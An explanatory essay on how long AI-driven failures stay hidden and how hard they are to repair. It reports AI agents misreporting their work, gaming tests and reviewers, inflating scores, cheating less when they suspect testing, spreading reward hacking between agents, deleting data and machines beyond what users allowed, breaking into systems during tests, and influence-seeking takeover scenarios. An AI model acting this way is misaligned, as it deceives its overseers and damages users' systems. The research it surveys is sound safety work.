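Max Harms thinks careful people could do better than this. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he considers whether a very cautious group could start with a fairly capable AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it fully accepts correction. The group could reword the AI's arguments to remove persuasive tricks, then show them to sceptical philosophers and researchers. It could also isolate copies of the AI and watch how they behave when they seem to believe nobody is looking.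 None of these tests would be conclusive, but evidence from many of them could add up, just as a teacher can eventually conclude that a student knows algebra after seeing them pass many varied tests.

Harms guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining the attempt, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about what to aim for a 70% chance. If the three are independent:

chance of success = 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

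He calls this thinking out loud, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the three problems are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30% on the same guesses. Harms considers the whole attempt reckless, but he denies that anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

Wentworth replied that training can reward an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for problems, but cannot directly reward the search. In his experience, when people can't measure what they care about and choose a substitute, they are often badly wrong about what it measures and would do better to ignore it. Some fields avoid this problem because enough customers can recognise a bad product. Harms answered that researchers can also look inside an AI system, if only crudely. Doing so reliably would weaken every premise on the list, much as an investor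 who can see a fund's holdings doesn't have to wait for a crash.

### Whether the loss of control would last

A society could miss a problem for years and still correct it. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) describes five things that might prevent the correction. Anyone who gives up a useful system first loses ground to competitors. Companies that profit from the systems lobby against limits. People disagree about whether anything is wrong, and they forget how to do the work themselves. The AI systems may also resist correction because it would lower their scores.

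Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori communities gained from trade with the British, and each one needed guns because its neighbours had them. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for the equivalent of about 225,000 New Zealand dollars today, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future. Māori gave up much of their land through sales that could look reasonable at the time, but the loss was noticed, and some Māori fought wars over it. The case shows how people can fail to reverse a loss of control that they can see, but it is weak evidence about a loss that nobody sees.

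It also involved settlers who wanted the land and used force to take it. Critics of the 2019 essay have made a similar point about AI. Competition, lobbying, disagreement and lost skills can delay a correction, but they don't make it impossible while people can still find the fault and change the system. The loss is permanent only if something stops them, and the obvious candidate is AI that seeks power. Christiano has largely accepted this, writing in a later clarification, quoted beneath the original essay, that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". The argument for permanent loss, unlike the argument for hidden loss, therefore has to assume that something will stop people from correcting the fault.

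Clarke suggests that if AI advances very quickly, the first warning may already be fatal, but if it advances slowly, people may ignore the warnings or never get a clear one. He leans towards thinking that faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even after they are alarmed.

A postponed failure may still come soon. Christiano told Shulman that perhaps only about a year would pass between things going wrong and an obvious takeover, because the economy would be changing so fast by then. Madoff's fraud stayed hidden for well over a decade. An AI-driven failure might stay hidden for a small fraction of that time and still come to light too late to correct.

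## What AI systems show so far about the delay

By late 2026, researchers had evidence that AI systems can lengthen the delay by making poor work look good and shorten it by finding faults before anyone gets hurt. Almost all of this evidence comes from software and research, where a wrong result can be discovered within days, so it is a weak guide to the delay in loans and bridges.

### Reports that look better than the work

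The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives large, difficult projects to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and often lets teams of them run unsupervised. He described the results in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). The agents often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making that clear. Greenblatt would believe a project was going well and later find out that the agents had achieved much less than he had thought.

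In one case Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through a job. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model wrote that the old versions remained for compatibility. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried the program. He then asked the model whether it had done the restructuring, and it said it hadn't.

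The tests were a proxy for a working program, and the delay was short only because he tried the program himself. Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed error messages, but the agent reported that the job was done. He noticed the failure when he started using the machines.

Greenblatt found that having a second AI system review the first one's work helped. But agents that chose their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a softer review. Some write-ups convinced a reviewer that work involving cheating was sound, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. The runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's opinion could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress.

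He estimates that he solved about 80% of one part of the problem and 50% of another by using instructions tailored to his own projects. Reviewers also seemed to be worse at judging a project when its agents had already been working under regular reviews. He offers this only as an impression, but it would be expected if the work had adapted to the reviewers.

All of this is one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6. He did not count failures in a random sample of tasks, and he says his way of working makes them more common and easier to see. Someone who works closely with an AI system on ordinary programming should see far fewer of these failures. He also found that the models were mostly honest when asked directly. If he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. Some of these delays would therefore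 have ended as soon as someone asked.

### Checks by people who knew what to expect

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to beat a strong existing method. Neither model had seen the published method or had internet access.

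Neither came close, but both inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Suppose a useless method leaves the true score at 50, and chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of one point. A single run will score 50 on average, but the best of ten will average about 51.5, and the best of a hundred about 52.5. A few new runs would average about 50 again.

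The models' written reasoning showed that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. After Owen and Bye removed the inflation and allowed for the extra time Sol's method needed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

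The exaggeration was short-lived because people read the submissions and transcripts, and knew from the published paper how large a real improvement should be. Most people who ask an AI system for new research will have no published result to compare it with. Transcripts may also help less in future, because models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative about how they reach their answers.

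In a similar experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the graders were even better informed. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Anyone who judged the work by whether the code ran would have rated it much higher than the authors did.

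### Whether newer models exaggerate less

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist where even human experts disagree about what good work is.

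If he is right, the average lag could rise while exaggeration becomes rarer. Suppose a company's AI agents exaggerate 100 times a year, and people discover 90 of these cases within a day and the other ten after a year. Better training then removes 85 of the quick cases and two of the slow ones. Only 13 cases remain, but eight of them take a year to discover.

An employee of an AI company, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepted that the behaviour was more common than they had thought, but argued that current models do not scheme against their developers and will generally admit mistakes. On this view, the exaggeration comes from simple habits learned in training, which are easier to detect than a deliberate plan. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less confident that no model ever covers up its cheating on purpose, since it might happen too rarely for anyone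 to notice.

Later models have not settled the matter. The testing organisation METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

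| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | about 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. A tester who had missed the cheating would have reported the last figure, which is more than 20 times the first.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see, and that OpenAI had found and shared incidents of its own. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. It would worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The difficulty is that testers observe only a product:

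detected cheating = actual cheating × share of cheating that the tests catch

If detected cheating falls from 30% of tasks to 10%, the model may be cheating less, or it may still be cheating on 30% of tasks while the tests now catch only a third of those cases.

A fall of about this size occurred in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who writes as peralice, measured how often models took forbidden shortcuts in tasks designed to tempt them. Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 took them about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The model's account of its work sounded so honest that peralice at first thought the grading software had recorded some of the cheating by mistake. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported.

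Fable 5.2 also cheated less when it had reason to think it was being tested. When peralice added a line to one task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a good score on such a test would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and more of its cheating would go unnoticed until later failures exposed it.

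The developers still treat some of these habits as current problems. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for customers, includes advice on what to do when the model ends its turn before finishing the work. The advice alone doesn't show how often this happens. Greenblatt's year runs until April 2027. So far, one serious kind of cheating seems to have become rarer, while exaggeration has changed less.

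### Code that works now and breaks later

Exaggeration is a problem with how work is reported. The work itself can also cause trouble later, even if it is correct when it is finished, as when a programmer takes a shortcut that makes the next feature hard to add. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this by making agents build on their own earlier work.

Each of the 36 problems has between three and eight steps. In one, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. The tool must handle two more programming languages at the second step and another three at the fifth. An agent that built Python's rules into every part of the tool now has to rewrite much of it, while an agent that kept those rules separate can add rules for the new languages. At each step, the agent sees only the new request and the code it has already written, not the tests or later requirements.

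None of the 15 models completed any problem without error. GPT-5.5 did best, with code that passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. That figure understates the models' performance, because each step reruns the tests from earlier steps, so one old mistake can cause failures at every later step. On a fairer measure, which counts only tests of the main features requested at each step, the success rate fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last.

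The code also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues gave each function, or section of a program, a weight:

weight = number of separate paths through the function × √(lines of code)

They then calculated *erosion*, the share of the total weight that lies in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one large function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 20 × 10 = 200. It also has ten small functions with four paths and 25 lines each, which weigh 20 each and 200 together. Its erosion is 50%. An agent then adds a new feature to the large function, which grows to 30 paths and 225 lines and weighs 450. Erosion rises to 69%. Every test may still pass, but the next person to change that function has much more to understand.

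Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. It averaged 68% in their code, compared with 34% in 473 programs that people had published openly. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps as the model copied nearly the same code for each of seven options. When instructed to avoid bloated code, the agents started with cleaner code, but in most cases it then kept deteriorating. Those instructions also slightly lowered the share of steps at which everything worked.

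This is what we would expect from Wang and Huang's theorem about evaluations that cover only some qualities of a piece of work, since ordinary tests check whether code works now, not whether somebody can extend it. But the experiment does not prove that messy code caused the later failures. The last steps may have been harder, and if an agent crashed, every remaining step counted as a failure. A good control would be to give some agents a tidy version of the program halfway through and see whether they did better on the remaining steps. Orlanski and colleagues also cite a longer study, EvoClaw, in which agents worked through 98 stages and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

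The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and better ones have appeared since. Coding agents still sometimes repeat existing code instead of merging it, and Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 includes advice for when this happens.

In the study, GPT-5.5 took six minutes per step on average, so it finished eight steps in less than an hour. A human team that added one feature a month would need eight months to reach the same point. Even if a bad design causes trouble after the same number of changes, the trouble arrives far sooner. A company could use this speed to test a new program by asking agents to add several plausible future features to a trial copy and seeing whether the program can accommodate them. The test's value would depend on how well the company guesses what customers will want.

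### Accidents in real use

AI agents have also done damage outside experiments. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when writing code. In one incident inside the company, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

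In both cases people discovered the damage quickly, because missing data is hard to overlook. A fault that does nothing until some rare condition arises can go undetected for much longer. The Heartbleed flaw, an accidental error by human programmers, let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. It first appeared in a released version of a widely used security program in March 2012, and researchers announced it in April 2014.

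Nobody can yet know how long the worst faults in AI-written code will stay hidden, because most of that code is too new. Suppose programmers have used AI to write code at a steady rate for two years, and each hidden fault has the same chance of causing a failure every year, taking ten years on average. Only about 9% of the faults would have caused a failure by now, all within two years of being written. An investigator who averaged the known cases would conclude that AI-written faults cause failures quickly, even though the true average is ten years. The ACFE's figures on fraud have the same weakness.

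A fair comparison would take human-written and AI-written code from the same months and follow both for the same length of time. Software companies could do this fairly easily if they recorded which changes came from AI, because their systems already store the date of every change.

### A flaw found before anyone relied on it

The clearest example of AI shortening the delay comes from cryptography. HAWK was a *digital signature scheme*, a way for a computer to check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, for schemes that would stay secure even against quantum computers. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

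In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics of a kind that earlier researchers had proved would help an attacker, though they had not established whether anyone could find one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of some 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

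The flaw in HAWK caused no losses because nobody was using the scheme yet. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition, and considers the episode encouraging because the review worked as intended. Without the discovery, HAWK might have become a standard, and the flaw might have come to light only after websites and banks had adopted it. Alternatively, human reviewers might have found it in the next round. They had already broken several other candidates in NIST's competitions, including one that they broke in an hour on a laptop.

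Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in impressive results, but anyone can run this attack and see that it works. The model's second result was harder to check. In a week, it found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was right. Anthropic expects human checking to become the slow step in this kind of work. If so, faster searches will shorten the delay only as far as people can keep up with checking the results.

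HAWK's flaw was an honest error, and its designers had published everything about the scheme so that others could attack it. But people who game a measure usually control the evidence. Tricolor's lenders could have found loans pledged twice without AI, by comparing their lists of loan numbers, but each lender saw only its own list. An AI system examining photographs of the Morandi bridge could have missed any corrosion inside the concrete.

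Where auditors do have the records, AI could still help a great deal by checking all of them. Suppose a lender holds 10,000 loan files, of which 100 are fake. An auditor who reads 50 files at random has about a 40% chance of finding a fake. An AI system that reads all 10,000 but recognises only one fake in twenty will catch five on average, and has over a 99% chance of catching at least one. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the genuine files, a small team could manage to sort the fakes from the roughly 99 false alarms.

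The calculation assumes that the system's misses are independent. A borrower who can use the same AI system may keep rewriting the fake files until the system accepts them, and it will then miss all 100. Cheaper checking can also give companies more reason to cheat, as in Povel and colleagues' model. AI is therefore most likely to shorten the lag where an independent party has full access to the records and can change its checks without warning.

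### How soon failure shows

How much AI changes the delay also depends on what it takes to expose a failure. AI can speed this up when it only takes more work, but not when people have to wait for events in the world, which happen no faster than before.

| Kind of work | Typical wait before failure shows | What AI can speed up | What it cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that crashes when it runs | Seconds | Writing, testing and repair | Almost nothing |
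| A program that is hard to extend | Several rounds of changes | The changes themselves | Learning what users will want |
| A new way of training AI | Hours to weeks | Running and comparing experiments | Large training runs |
| A loan | Months to years | Applications and checks on documents | The borrower's income and the next recession |
| A building or bridge | Decades | Design and the analysis of inspections | Corrosion and the next earthquake |

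A single piece of work can belong in more than one row. A banking program may pass its tests in seconds, contain a security flaw that nobody exploits for two years, and approve loans that go bad after four years. A manager who sees the tests pass learns very little about the program's security or the quality of its loans.

AI probably already shortens the delay for software that fails in ordinary use. There is much less reason to expect this for loans and buildings. An AI system can approve a mortgage in a minute, but a borrower who will lose their job in 2029 still has it in 2026. Any shortening for loans and buildings has to come from better early checks, which are the kind of hard-to-verify work in which Greenblatt found that AI systems exaggerated most. His evidence does not show that they would exaggerate in the same way about mortgages or viaducts.

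Slow results also make it harder to train an honest system. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to choose mortgages and, to get results within a year, scores each loan by whether the borrower makes the first 12 payments. One borrower can afford $1,300 a month. A standard loan costs $1,500 a month, and the borrower would soon fall behind. Another loan costs $1,100 a month for two years and $1,900 after that, much like many subprime mortgages before 2008. With this loan, the borrower would make the first 24 payments and default in the third year. The second loan scores much higher in training, although a careful lender would have offered neither.

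The developer could score each loan over three years instead. But in 2026 the system could then learn only from loans made in 2023 or earlier, when interest rates and house prices were different. A system for assessing bridges would have to learn from structures designed decades ago. A developer who cannot wait that long has to train the system on inspection grades, load tests and simulations, which are also proxies.

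## Whether an AI-driven collapse would be larger and harder to repair

An AI system can repeat a mistake far more often than one employee, so the same flaw may do more damage even if it is found just as quickly. The damage also depends on whether many systems fail together and whether people can still do the work themselves.

### Volume, error rate and lag

Suppose a lender's staff approve 100 loans a month, and 2% of them are bad in a way that nobody notices for 24 months. At a steady rate:

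hidden bad cases at discovery = decisions per month × share that are bad × lag in months

The lender discovers 48 bad loans. If an AI system approves 10,000 loans a month with the same error rate and lag, the lender discovers 4,800. A lower error rate or a shorter lag offsets some of the increase:

| Loans per month | Share that are bad | Lag | Bad loans at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 24 months | 48 |
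| 10,000 | 2% | 24 months | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 24 months | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 6 months | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 6 months | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 24 months | 48 |
| 10,000 | 2% | about a week | 48 |

An AI system that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the staff, and whose mistakes are found four times as fast, still leaves six times as many bad loans. Early discovery matters even more while use is growing. If the number of loans doubles every six months, more than half of the bad loans made over two years come from the last six months.

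If 100 lenders had each approved 100 loans a month with the same error rate and lag, they would also have had 4,800 hidden bad loans between them. AI raises the total only if it makes errors more common or slower to surface, or leads to loans that nobody would otherwise have made. But if all the lenders use one system, they all make the same mistake until somebody notices it. They lose the warning they could get if their mistakes differed and one lender got into trouble first.

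### Shared mistakes

Using models from several companies should help, but only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, answered by 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

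To see how this could affect people, Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, each firm hired one person. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the newest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes, so better accuracy can outweigh a loss of variety.

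Agreement needs careful measurement, because two very good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a score that in simplified form is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, they agree 9 points more than chance, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full score also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher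 scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

The main challenge to such findings is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Nikhil Garg had earlier worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9%. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model ever misses one, and each model independently misses 60% of the rest, both will be wrong on 18% of all questions, although they share no flaw. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

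Jo and colleagues then found a problem with their own correction. It measures difficulty by how many models fail, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when they analysed them alone, but alike when they included other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models shared blind spots or the questions were hard. The answer makes little difference to the size of a collapse, because the systems fail on the same cases either way. It matters more for prevention, because a human reviewer can catch a mistake peculiar to AI but may also fail on a case that is hard for everyone.

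### The value of a second opinion

If several forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging *N* of them is only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This second estimate is less reliable because some of the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

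People also make the same mistakes as each other. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification, for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

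Combining the programs still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 cases each because at least two of their members shared a flaw. Voting protected users from one program that failed more than 10,000 times, but not from misunderstandings that programmers shared.

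Other tests of voting also found modest gains. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Combining programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of that gain. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models that seemed to produce their answers in different ways, and these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

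### Cheating that spreads between agents

The formula for hidden bad cases treats the error rate as fixed, but the rate may rise if agents copy one another's bad work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found this effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the supplied tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and report the problem if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

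When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that programs passing those tests would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

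Some agents still copied cheats that had been caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

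Vaid planted one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents gave warnings, the share reached only 12%.

The spread had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, seeing an accepted cheat on one problem raised the share of agents that cheated on the next from 32% to 70%, but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

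Most of the agents ran a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem that nobody could solve honestly. In ordinary work an agent usually has an honest way to succeed, so it has less reason to copy a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they can't show how often one appears in real use. They do show that a company can't estimate a team's error rate by testing one agent alone. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it has also passed hidden tests.

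### Failure everywhere at once

Software has a large advantage over bridges if its failures come one at a time. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI system to make payments, and a rare type of invoice makes it send money to the wrong account. Each company receives such an invoice about once in 1,000 months, so the first failure comes after about a month. If the developer finds the flaw and corrects every copy within two days, the chance that another company is hit in the meantime is about 7%. With 100 flawed bridges, repairs took two years and one more bridge fell.

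Now suppose the trigger is a date, such as 29 February 2028. All 1,000 companies send the money that day, so a fix that takes two days comes too late for all of them. However quickly developers can repair the software, a shared trigger removes the third of the four levels of recovery, which is that similar cases are still standing.

Christiano described an extreme version in 2019, which he called a "correlated automation failure". He imagined a world that depends on AI systems in government, business and the armed forces. Some of these systems seek influence, and they behave well only until people could no longer recover from a failure and replace them. He expected the failure to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in unfamiliar conditions, making conditions stranger for the others, which would start to fail too, and frightened people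 would then make further mistakes.

Part of this argument doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own. Systems trained on ordinary conditions can all do badly in a crisis, just as the mortgage-rating models did when house prices fell everywhere. People could then switch the systems off and rebuild, though that might be very hard if rebuilding depended on them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky point out in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to running the American electricity grid, while AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure of either the grid or AI could therefore make the other harder to restart.

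### Whether people could take over

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. Even workers who keep their jobs may get worse at them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations).

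The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to notice things, but the study did not compare them with similar doctors who never used it, and other things had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Since AI usually raises detection in controlled trials, this suggests that lost skill was not the whole cause. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose much skill.

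There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils who had no chatbot, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without one. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided the harm. If AI keeps a company's junior staff from learning their jobs in the same way, the company may not notice until its senior staff retire.

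Aviation has had automation for longer, and in a 2014 study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble with the kind of judgement people would need most in a collapse: keeping track of where they were, planning the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

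Whole organisations can sometimes keep working without their computer systems. When criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's public health service in May 2021, it shut down its network and hospitals went back to pen and paper. They cancelled many appointments but kept treating emergencies, because the doctors and nurses were still there and knew what to do. The service took about four months to restore its systems. A lender that had replaced its loan officers with AI would have no loan officers to fall back on. It could measure this risk by switching the AI off for a day and counting how many applications the remaining staff could process.

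### Rollback and its limits

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI thought this was partly because it had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training. Its usual tests had looked good, although a few expert testers felt something was off. Users complained, and three days after the release OpenAI began restoring the previous version. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, but OpenAI could fix it for all of them from one place.

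The same reach lets a flaw spread quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many would no longer start and so could not receive the correction, which meant people had to repair them by hand. An AI system that installs its own updates could fail in the same way, though no AI was involved in this case. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

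Releasing an update to 1% of users first limits the damage to those users if the fault appears within the trial period. It gives no protection against a fault that takes 24 months to appear unless the trial lasts that long. Rolling back to the previous version after two years may also fail, because that version may have the same flaw or may no longer work with everything built since. Even if the rollback works, it does not cancel the 4,800 bad loans already made.

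AI can help find the bad loans, though. An AI lender that keeps good records can run a corrected system over all 240,000 loans it approved in those two years, and perhaps renegotiate the bad ones before the borrowers default. Having loan officers reread that many files would be too expensive. The corrected system needs independent testing first, because it may miss the same risks as the original.

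Since some faults will get past every test, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society's resilience must become central to managing AI risks. They call it the most neglected defence today and treat model alignment as only one part of what is needed. They expect powerful models to be widely available, so protection can't depend on every developer being careful. They also think people and organisations will adapt slowly, whatever the technology can do. If they are right, there is still time to keep manual procedures and trained staff in place. Pendleton and colleagues are more worried about time, and warn that changing course will become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into critical infrastructure.

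### The break-ins of 2026

Small failures are useful only if they lead to correction, and several occurred in 2026. Besides the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Tieman and Markou note that refusals were rare among the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack. If each of 300 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of at least one doing so would be 95%. If all 300 react to the same situation in the same way, the chance could be as low as 1%. More copies of a model may therefore add very little protection.

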